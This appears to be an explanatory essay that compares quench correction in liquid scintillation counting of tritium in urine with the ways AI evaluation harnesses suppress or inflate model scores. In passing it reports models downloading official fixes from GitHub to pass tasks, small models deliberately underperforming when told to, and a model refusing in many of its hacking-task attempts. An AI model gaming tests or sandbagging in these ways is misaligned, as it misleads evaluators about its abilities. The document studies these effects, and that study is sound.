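Instruments also differ in ways other than their indicator scales. Piraner and Jones (2020), in *The effect of quench agent on urine bioassay for various radionuclides*, made curves for strontium-90 and americium-241 on two types of counter, using up to 0.5 millilitres of nitromethane on the Quantulus 1220 and up to 0.3 millilitres on the Tri-Carb 3110.

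Opinions differ on how closely the cocktail in the standards has to match the one in the samples. Revvity says its nitromethane standards, which use a toluene cocktail, work with a wide variety of cocktails and quenchers. NIST's procedure for comparing a solution with a standard calls for at least six vials of each, as alike in chemical composition as possible. Staff then repeat the comparison with a second cocktail and a second counter. The required accuracy explains some of the difference. NIST reports typical uncertainties of 0.3% to 1.5% for these comparisons, while a laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample is contaminated can tolerate much more. Still, Revvity is describing its own product, and a laboratory can easily check the claim by adding a known activity to a few of its own samples.

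### Colour and chemical quench

The standards may contain the wrong quencher even when the nuclide, counter, window and cocktail are right. Takiue found that coloured samples and chemically quenched samples can have different efficiencies at the same indicator reading.

The difference arises because a chemical quencher weakens every flash by roughly the same fraction, wherever in the vial it happens, while the loss from a coloured substance depends on how far the light travels through the liquid. Lilley points out that absorption in the vial's wall acts more like chemical quench, since most of the light crosses about the same thickness of wall.

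A flash near one side of the vial might have half a centimetre of liquid between it and one tube and 2.5 centimetres between it and the other. If the sample is strongly coloured and absorbs a little over half the light in each centimetre, 67% of the light survives the short path and 14% survives the long one, so the nearer tube receives about five times as much light as the other.

That matters because the counter records a flash only when both tubes fire. If a flash releases an average of six electrons in all, split evenly, each tube averages three and the chance that both fire is 90%. If the split is five to one, the chance is only 63%. The average total light is the same in both cases, so an indicator based on the summed pulses can give similar readings for two vials whose efficiencies are quite different.

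Yet Bukowski (1992) and Effertz (1993) found identical tritium curves for chemical and colour quench. These results can be consistent with Takiue's. In a pale sample that absorbs 5% of the light in each centimetre, the same two paths let through about 97% and 88%, so the tubes receive nearly equal amounts of light. The curves should agree closely for lightly coloured samples and separate as the colour deepens. The size of the gap also depends on the nuclide, the counter and the indicator, so a laboratory with dark samples has to test its own system.

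If the two curves differ, one remedy is to measure a second indicator. Atallah, Rauschenbach and colleagues (1977), in *Determination of the Liquid Scintillation Counting Efficiency*, recorded the external standard's spectrum both from the summed pulses of the two tubes and from the pulses of a single tube. The ratio of the counts in the same range of the two spectra, R, responds differently to colour quench and chemical quench. They combined R with an ordinary channels ratio from the external standard.

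To use the two readings, the laboratory prepares a chemical series of standards, quenched with a chemical, and a colour series, quenched with a dye. Suppose the chemical series has an R of 1.0 and an efficiency of 30% at the unknown sample's channels ratio, while the colour series has an R of 1.4 and an efficiency of 24%. If the sample has an R of 1.2, it is halfway between the two series, so the laboratory takes its efficiency to be about 27%. If the laboratory had only the chemical series, it would have used 30% and reported an activity about 10% too low.

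The main drawback is the extra series of standards. *Method for determining counting efficiency in a liquid scintillation counting system*, a patent, says that the two-indicator methods of Lang, Takiue and Ring all need at least two sets of standards and two to four times as many curves. Takiue's method also uses the sample's own spectrum, so it fails when the sample is too weak. The inventors were promoting a single indicator that would give the same curve for both kinds of quench, so they had a reason to stress these drawbacks, but the drawbacks are real. Lilley pursued the same goal with a computer simulation of a counter and found several corrections that do not depend on the kind of quench, though they apply only to homogeneous samples.

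### An indicator that changes with the count rate

A major advantage of an external standard is that its reading usually does not depend on the sample's activity. Kossert and Mougeot (2021), in *Improved activity standardization of 90Sr/90Y by means of liquid scintillation counting*, found an exception. They measured strontium-90 together with its decay product, yttrium-90, using both TDCR and efficiency tracing. With the existing methods of analysis, the difference between the two results was too large to ignore.

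Kossert and Mougeot traced the disagreement to two causes. The theoretical beta spectra were not accurate enough, so they recalculated them to allow for the exchange of electrons between the escaping beta particle and the atom. The indicators from the commercial counters also had a bias that depended on the count rate, which they attribute to overlap between the sample's spectrum and the external standard's. Once they had dealt with both causes, the two methods agreed very well.

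The counter is supposed to subtract the sample's contribution, but even a small remainder can distort a quench indicator such as SQP(E). This is the channel above which only a few of the external standard's counts fall, say 200 out of 40,000. Yttrium-90 emits beta particles of up to about 2,280 keV, so many of its pulses are higher than any from the standard. If the subtraction leaves 400 of these pulses behind, the 200th count from the top belongs to yttrium. SQP(E) is then too high, so the vial looks less quenched than it is and the corrected activity is too low.

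Tritium's pulses are far too small to interfere in this way, which may be why the problem gets little attention in routine work. Efficiency tracing is especially vulnerable because the laboratory makes the curve with tritium and then applies it to a nuclide that can shift the indicator. Kossert and Mougeot found the discrepancy because they had a second method with different weaknesses. A laboratory without a second method could dilute a strong sample with a blank of the same composition and measure it again. If the corrected activity does not fall in proportion to the dilution, the count rate may be affecting the indicator.

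### Tea as a quencher

Urine contains both coloured substances and chemical quenchers, so it is a good test of how closely the standards have to match the sample. Piraner and Jones work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which would have to measure many urine samples quickly after a nuclear or radiological incident to find out who had been contaminated. A quench curve suits that job better than adding tritium to every vial.

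Nitromethane is a common quencher for standards, but it has almost no colour. Piraner and Jones looked for something closer to urine. They used black tea for colour and mixed it with 10% urea, one of the main substances dissolved in urine. They steeped a Lipton tea bag in 200 millilitres of boiling water for ten minutes, then let the tea cool before mixing.

For the tritium curve they prepared eight vials, each with 15 millilitres of cocktail and 5 millilitres of watery liquid. The liquid was pure water in the first vial, and in the others they replaced more and more of the water with the tea mixture, up to all 5 millilitres for the Quantulus and 4 for the Tri-Carb. The real samples had 5 millilitres of urine in 15 of cocktail, so volume and water content stayed the same throughout.

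They then tested the curves on donated urine to which the laboratory had added known amounts of tritium. They used two counters of each type and made more than 20 runs on different days, with a counting time of five minutes per sample. Piraner and Jones report these differences between the average result and the true value, in becquerels (decays per second) per litre:

| Tritium in the urine (Bq/L) | Error on the Quantulus 1220 | Error on the Tri-Carb 3110 |
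|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.9% | +1.1% |
| 100,000 | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | −3.1% | −4.1% |
| 3,000,000 | +1.7% | +2.3% |

The largest error is about 4%, and the quench curve may not have caused it. All four materials were urine prepared in the same way, so a faulty curve should have pushed all the results for one counter in the same direction. Instead, both types of counter read low at 1,000,000 Bq/L and high at 3,000,000 Bq/L. An error in preparing the test samples would explain that pattern better. Single measurements are less accurate than these averages, and at 8,000 Bq/L they typically varied by 5% to 6%.

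Piraner and Jones conclude that tea with urea imitates urine better than nitromethane in water or tea alone. The tea mixture works well in their tests, but they give no error figures for tritium with the rejected quenchers, so we can't tell how much worse those would have been.

The best quencher also depended on the nuclide. Nitromethane kept the errors within 5% for americium-241 and 2% for strontium-90, and adding tea did not help. Both nuclides produce flashes bright enough that a slight mismatch in the type of quench hardly affects the count. For phosphorus-32, the best choice was nitromethane in water on the Quantulus and tea with nitromethane on the Tri-Carb. All the errors for phosphorus-32 were within 3%.

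A reference model in an AI evaluation would have to meet the same condition as the tea. When the harness makes it fail tasks it could otherwise do, the reasons would have to be much the same as for the model under test. A similar overall score would not be enough to show that they were.

### Removing quench instead of correcting it

A correction can restore the right average, but it cannot restore the precision that the lost counts would have provided. In *Determination of Total Tritium in Urine from Residents*, the formula for the smallest concentration that the method can detect amounts to

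**minimum detectable concentration = 4.66 × √(background rate / counting time) / (volume × efficiency)**

With 4 millilitres of urine, a background of 0.035 counts per second, a counting time of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) and an efficiency of 35.2%, the minimum detectable activity is 2.52 Bq/L. If quench halved the efficiency, this minimum would double, even if the laboratory knew the new efficiency exactly. To restore the original minimum by extending the count, the laboratory would need to count each sample for four times as long, or almost three days.

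Removing the quencher is often better than correcting for it. Watanabe and Kuwabara (2006), in *Ultraviolet photolysis of urine for suppression of color quenching*, bleached urine with ultraviolet light and hydrogen peroxide, which let them raise the share of urine in the vial from 2% to 40% without a significant loss of efficiency. The vial then holds twenty times as much tritium, a far larger gain than any quench curve could provide. But Piraner and Jones object that the treatment adds a step to the preparation and leaves unwanted light in the spectrum, since ultraviolet can make a sample glow. For a laboratory that must screen many people after an accident, the extra step is a serious drawback.

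Distillation removes chemical quenchers as well as colour. In Standard Methods' *7500-3H B*, a method for measuring tritium in water, the laboratory distils the sample with alkaline permanganate, which holds back most quenching materials along with radioactive iodine and carbon. The technician distils almost to dryness so that all the tritiated water passes over. For tissue and other solids, laboratories can burn the sample and collect the tritium as water and the carbon-14 as carbon dioxide. Both treatments can lose radioactivity before the sample reaches the vial, and neither a quench curve nor a standard added afterwards will reveal the loss.

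Many laboratories both treat the sample and correct the count. In *Pharmacokinetics and excretion of 14C-omacetaxine in patients with advanced solid tumors*, a study that followed a radioactive cancer drug through the body, researchers mixed 0.2 millilitres of blood with a dissolving agent and half a millilitre of 30% peroxide. They warmed the mixture to about 43 °C to start the bleaching, then left it in a cool, dark place for at least an hour before adding the cocktail. The wait gives light from chemical reactions time to fade. They still applied a quench curve to the counts because bleaching removes the colour of blood but not all of its chemical quench.

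## What lowers a model's score, and by how much

Chemists can identify the step at which each kind of quench acts, and evaluators can likewise sort lost successes by the part of the harness that caused them. To measure a loss, researchers run one model on the same tasks in two versions of the harness. The scores nearly always differ a little, because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Bjarnason and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, ran unchanged setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and the scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 3-point gap in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence that the harness matters.

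### Prompt format

A language model predicts which text is likely to come next, so layout details that mean nothing to a human reader can affect its answer. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) varied only such details, for example the separator after a label or the use of capitals. In the worst case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model of that year, differed by 76 points between formats, which showed that a score from one arbitrary format could be almost meaningless.

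Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, and a more recent experiment found far smaller effects on accuracy. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the same problems in two framings. One was worded like an exam and asked the model to show its steps, while the other casually asked for only the answer. They tested both framings at medium and high reasoning settings.

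On arithmetic and calendar problems, with 50 runs per condition, the exam framing lengthened the model's reasoning by about 360 characters at the medium setting and 300 at the high one. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium and 12 at high. The 12-point rise is six answers out of 50, which could well be chance, and accuracy was hardly more likely to improve on the problems where the reasoning grew most. Telling the model that someone would review its reasoning lengthened the reasoning by more than 1,000 characters, but accuracy fell by 4 points at the medium setting and rose by 8 at the high one. With 24 runs per condition, those changes are one answer and two answers.

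Framing changed the kind of mistake the model made. It gave eight confident wrong answers with praise for confidence, compared with four with praise for caution. Exam headings in Urdu raised accuracy by 8 points at the medium setting and lowered it by 12.5 points at the high setting, again with only 24 runs each.

Ahmed and colleagues tested one fairly small model, and they varied tone and instructions rather than the separators and capitals that Sclar's group had changed. Their results suggest that wording now affects style much more than ability, but a bad format could still lower another model's score. An evaluator can check for this with little effort by running a sample of tasks in several formats.

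### Answer extraction

A change of style can still lower a model's score if the scoring code is strict. In the arithmetic runs, the exam framing cut the share of replies that contained only the answer by 42 percentage points at the medium setting and 40 at the high one. A program that accepted only a bare number would have rejected about 20 more replies in every 50, many of them correct. The scores would have suggested a large loss of ability, although accuracy had, if anything, risen slightly.

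Fixing the format does not always raise the score much. In another test, Ahmed and colleagues asked the model to repair 19 short pieces of code and return only the corrected version in a marked block. At the high reasoning setting, the exam framing raised the share of replies in the right format by 26 points. The share that also passed a check on the code itself rose by only 5 points, or one snippet. Most of the replies that gained the right format still contained a bad repair, so a program that accepted other formats would have found few correct repairs among them.

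Scoring rules can also make a score too high. At most 35% of the replies complied when the prompt required exactly three DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). Every reply passed when the prompt allowed the model to admit uncertainty instead, although about three quarters of them contained no reference.

### Missing and broken tools

A model that can't run its code has to guess whether the code works. A tool that fails can be worse than none, because the model may spend the rest of the attempt trying to get it to respond. In METR's (2024) tests, for example, an agent built with LangChain, a popular programming library, performed very poorly until METR replaced its command tools with versions that shortened long outputs and stopped commands that hung.

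Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, measured the effect of better tools on a model's score. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model has only a command line, and added four tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files. On the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild an existing program from scratch, the score rose by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

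Removing tools doesn't always lower a model's score. Liu and Han took either the file-editing tools or the command line out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard software repairs. In both cases, the number of successful repairs stayed within one of the unmodified runs. A model that loses its editing tools can still edit files from the command line, and a strong model finds such substitutes easily. Extra tools can even lower the score. Zhang and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

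The loss is harder to avoid when the task requires information that the model can get only through a tool. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules, in five harnesses. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. The choice of harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The apparent contrast between models could be partly due to chance (p = 0.07).

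The harness with only minimal code connecting it to the benchmark lost about three quarters of its successes, a far larger loss than any of these.

Tools can also inflate a score. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. An evaluator who chose a harness only by its score would have kept the inflated runs.

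### Scaffold and context handling

Early research measured the value of a good scaffold in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, which covered tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The paper's measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The AI Security Institute gives a range of five to twenty times for elicitation techniques. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe the 2023 results as gains of 10 to 100 times for some techniques, including about 10 times for a scaffold called LATS. These figures come from selected techniques on old models and cannot be converted into points on a current benchmark.

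A 2024 METR experiment directly measured how much further training and better scaffolding raised GPT-4's score on 195 tasks, which ranged from web searches to server repairs. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. The base GPT-4 model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same simple scaffold. Adding better prompts and tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, raised the score to 38%, but this last gain was not statistically significant.

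METR tentatively concluded that a competently trained model can gain little from modest extra work. But it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may exaggerate the gain from training, and it had no access to the model's weights, which may have limited the gain from extra work. Two off-the-shelf scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so a careless scaffold could lower a score about as much as an elaborate one could raise it.

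Recent comparisons disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, on which the scores of six leading models span 4.9 points in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. According to *Mingbird* (2026), Starace compared three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and found that the same model's score varied by up to 28 points between scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that, for a given benchmark and price, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

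METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, seemed to beat METR's default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Liu and Han compared pairs of runs and counted the tasks that one run passed and the other failed. On the 45 hard repairs, the two runs typically differed on 13% of tasks when the harness changed, 13% when nothing changed, and 26% when the model changed.

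The studies disagree because Liu and Han compared finished products on a familiar type of task, while much of the leaderboard data that Gundlach and colleagues used compares a scaffold built for one benchmark with a single general-purpose one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that another baseline would have given different results.

The type of task also matters. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full product. On 300 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode scored about 6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 points higher with the strongest, and the two harnesses scored almost the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench and another benchmark of open-ended work, where only the stronger models consistently gained from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model cannot use a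 complicated harness on open-ended tasks, while a strong model hardly needs one for routine repairs. If that is right, scaffold losses will persist as models improve, because evaluators keep moving to harder tasks.

Even the direction of the effect can change, as in Liu and Han's runs. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better. One model, Seed2.1 Pro, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics.

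A single setting can lower a model's score. In Liu and Han's test on 445 repairs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. Judging from the logs, the cause was probably OpenCode's cap on the length of a single reply, which wouldn't have affected a model that writes shorter replies. Claude Code also cut off replies, in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 33 of its 34 attempts that ended with a cut-off reply failed. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's cap and reran the affected tasks, it passed 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86, but the difference was not statistically significant.

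Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less.

Context handling, the part of the harness that determines what the model still sees of its earlier work, has similarly mixed effects. If the harness keeps everything, a long history eventually exceeds what the model can read at once, and the attempt ends. This happened to Qwen3.8-27B in 11 of 45 attempts with mini-SWE-agent. But the model also failed most of those tasks with the other harnesses, which compress the history, so the overflow prevented few successes.

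Compressing the history can also lower a model's score. When Hu and colleagues added compression to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench, scores fell by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably because the summaries dropped requirements that the model needed later. Prompt tokens fell by 54% and 77%, respectively. But Liu and Han cite a result by Lewis in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model that can read only 20,000 tokens at once. Compression helps when the history would otherwise be too long for the model to read, but it may lower the score when the full history would fit.

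### Token budget

An agent's total token use grows faster than its number of steps, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 100 steps take about 5 million tokens and 200 steps take about 20 million. Until the harness compresses the history, a token budget ten times larger allows only about three times as many steps.

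The token budget hardly mattered in METR's 2024 experiment, because the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Recent models keep improving well past that point. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. An attempt at the full limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so the total cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

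AISI researchers then extended the work beyond hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. All ran in the same simple scaffold, which summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Each model made five attempts per task in which it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and five in which it received only an acknowledgement.

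The table gives the average gain over the budget that published evaluations usually allow, or over the largest of those budgets where they vary. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
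| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's gain was small, but its budget rose by little more than a third. Its gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, although an estimate from such a small budget increase is rough. The starting point also explains why a later AISI article, *More compute, more capability*, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. It measures from 1 million tokens to 10 million, and many published evaluations of these benchmarks stop near 1 million. For Humanity's Last Exam, it reports a rise of about 22% from 1 million to 5 million. It does not specify whether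 these figures are percentage points or relative gains.

The averages also don't show the large differences between models. The gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 ± 11 points, from a sample of only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that all six models' scores on Terminal-Bench were still climbing at the largest budget, by at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. The same was true of all ten models on AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, which allowed 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little when it gets no useful feedback.

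Some of the benefit comes from letting the model try again. Between the first submission and the best one, scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. The higher score is therefore a fair estimate of ability only for users who can check each answer, such as a programmer with a set of tests, and not for someone who asks an expert question without knowing the answer.

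An evaluator can also divide the same total budget among ten separate attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but it raised the averages on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro by only 3 points each. Newer models generally gained less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

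A fixed budget lowers newer models' scores more than older models', and this is the most important finding for a correction. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in that part of the analysis.

AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It describes this work as forthcoming and does not identify the tasks, so it is unclear whether the models lost an ability or the harness suited them less well.

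The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to advance. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

AISI earlier estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, which roughly fits that difference. Even the slower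 pace is faster than the earlier estimate, which covered a longer period.

A small token budget shortens a model's measured time horizon because models run out of tokens on long tasks first. In AISI's tests, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that models need roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. It also reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If that exponent describes how token use grows with human time, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, far less than the roughly thousandfold increase in AISI's estimates. Longer tasks clearly need more tokens, but these numbers are too uncertain to use for setting a budget.

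More tokens can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved once any submission was right, so their curves could not have shown such a decline. When they scored only the first or the last submission, results were lower on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

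### How large the losses are now

Dividing the lower score in a comparison by the higher one gives an efficiency like that of a counter:

| What differed | Model and tasks | Lower score | Higher score | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the benchmark (Liu and Han, citing Zheng and colleagues) | One model, coding tasks | 19.1% | 73.4% | 26% |
| Token budget (McFadyen and colleagues) | Average of six models, Humanity's Last Exam | about 30% | about 42% | about 71% |
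| mini-SWE-agent or Claude Code (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3.7-Max, ProgramBench | 42.9% | 52.3% | 82% |
| Policy by search or with a reviewer (*The Harness Is the Model*) | qwen3.8-flash-next, banking cases | 82.1% | 93.6% | 88% |
| OpenCode or mini-SWE-agent (Liu and Han) | Qwen3.8-27B, software repair | 70.1% | 79.3% | 88% |
| mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode (Hu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SWE-bench Pro | 33.7% | 34.3% | 98% |

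The true efficiencies may be lower, because a better harness than either of the two may exist.

Prompt wording now seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least in the one recent model that Ahmed and colleagues tested. The choice between well-made harnesses also seems to matter little when a strong model does routine software repair. A broken connection can hide most of a model's successes, but an evaluator who finds the fault can fix it. A short budget on long tasks can also lower scores greatly, and this is harder to correct because raising the budget costs money and some scores are still rising at the highest budget anyone has tried.

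The effects of tools, scaffolds and context handling lie mostly between these extremes and depend on the model. A laboratory can measure one quench curve for tritium and use it for thousands of samples, but an evaluator who wanted a similar curve for OpenCode would need a separate one for each model and type of task, and would have to remeasure the effect of the budget for every new generation of models.

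## How to tell that a harness is holding a model back

The surest way to tell whether a harness is holding a model back is to run the model again in a better one, but evaluators often don't have one. They then need a counterpart of the quench indicator. They could look for it in the evaluation's results, which correspond to the sample's own spectrum, or use a set of probe tasks, which would serve as an external standard.

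### Failures on easy tasks

A plot of success rate against task difficulty is the closest thing an evaluation has to a pulse-height spectrum. METR's 2024 guidelines describe the expected curve as a reversed S, with success near 100% on the easiest tasks and near zero on the hardest. If a model often fails fairly easy tasks, something may be wrong with the elicitation. Occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess can pass them.

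Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks, 25 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Passed by model A | Passed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 24 | 15 |
| Fairly easy | 17 | 14 |
| Fairly hard | 7 | 12 |
| Hardest | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Model B's results are what one would expect from a stronger model that can pass 83 of the tasks but runs in a harness that crashes in 40% of attempts. Crashes are as likely on easy tasks as on hard ones, so B passes only 60% of the tasks it finds trivial. That would be strange for a model that fails only when a task is too hard for it.

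Model A's profile looks normal, but its harness could still be lowering its score. A small token budget mostly cuts off long tasks, which tend to be the hard ones, so a strong model with too few tokens can look just like a weaker model with plenty. This check would miss many of the cases where a small budget lowers the score.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, can measure how odd a profile is. It gives each test-taker an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

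**P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

If a is 1, a model has an 88% chance of passing a question two units below its ability and a 12% chance of passing one two units above. The chance that it passes the easy question and fails the hard one is 77%, and the chance of the reverse is 1.4%, though both results give a score of one out of two. A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to the whole test by measuring how much less likely the model's answers are than a typical set from a test-taker of the same ability.

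*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to 71 models and 1,100 medical exam questions. Most of the weakest models did worse as the questions got harder, as expected. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, for example, fell steadily from 73.1% on the easiest group of questions to 2.6% on the hardest. But a CodeLlama model trained to write software did worse on the easy questions (9.6% correct) than on the medium ones (13.7%). OpenAI's Codex Mini, one of the strongest models, also did worse on the easiest group (88.5%) than on the next (98.1%).

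Luo and colleagues suspect that such models react to the surface format of a question, but they leave the cause open. The harness may be partly responsible, because models had to reply with a single letter and the scoring script counted replies in any other format as failures. Small irregularities were also common. More than half of the 20 highest-ranked models did worse on some group of questions than on a harder group, often by only two or three points. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much irregularity is normal before attributing any to the harness.

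The measure of difficulty can also hide a fault in the harness. Item response theory usually estimates a task's difficulty from the models' results. If every model ran in the same faulty harness, the tasks that the harness spoiled would look hard, and no model's profile would look odd.

The time a skilled person needs for a task is an independent measure, but it does not translate directly into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2, so a nearly flat success rate in that range is normal on these tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It is better to compare a model's profile with those of other models in good harnesses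 than with an ideal curve.

The test itself may also be faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists wrong answer keys, bad grading, ambiguous questions and questions that test an unrelated skill. An easy question that many strong models fail is probably faulty. If one model fails many questions that similar models pass, its harness is worth checking.

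METR also treats large variation between runs as a warning. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task might mean that the agent sometimes crashes, or that the instructions have two reasonable interpretations. On pass/fail tasks, however, a model at the limit of its ability will pass about half of its runs anyway, so mixed results are more suspicious on tasks well within its ability.

A multiple-choice score below chance would be an especially clear sign, because the evaluator knows the chance level without knowing anything about the model. Blind guessing on 100 four-option questions gives about 25 correct answers, give or take 4. A score of 10 would mean the model was avoiding correct answers or the scoring code was rejecting them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer,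 so a score at or above chance does not rule out suppression.

### Signs in the transcripts

A transcript is the log of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages, its tool requests and the tools' output. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reported on 6,390 transcripts. AISI had given each of nine models from two developers ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

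One model, which AISI calls B4, barely tried in about 30% of its attempts, which the pass rate alone would not have revealed. The transcripts of those attempts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were refusals, usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

How many tasks B4 failed to solve because of refusals depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 would normally solve a task in 30% of attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Random refusals in 30% of attempts would lower that chance only to 91%, but refusals in all ten would lower it to zero. AISI examined ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 hardly used the command line or Python at all. This suggests that the refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, and so could have reduced the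 number of solved tasks more than random refusals would.

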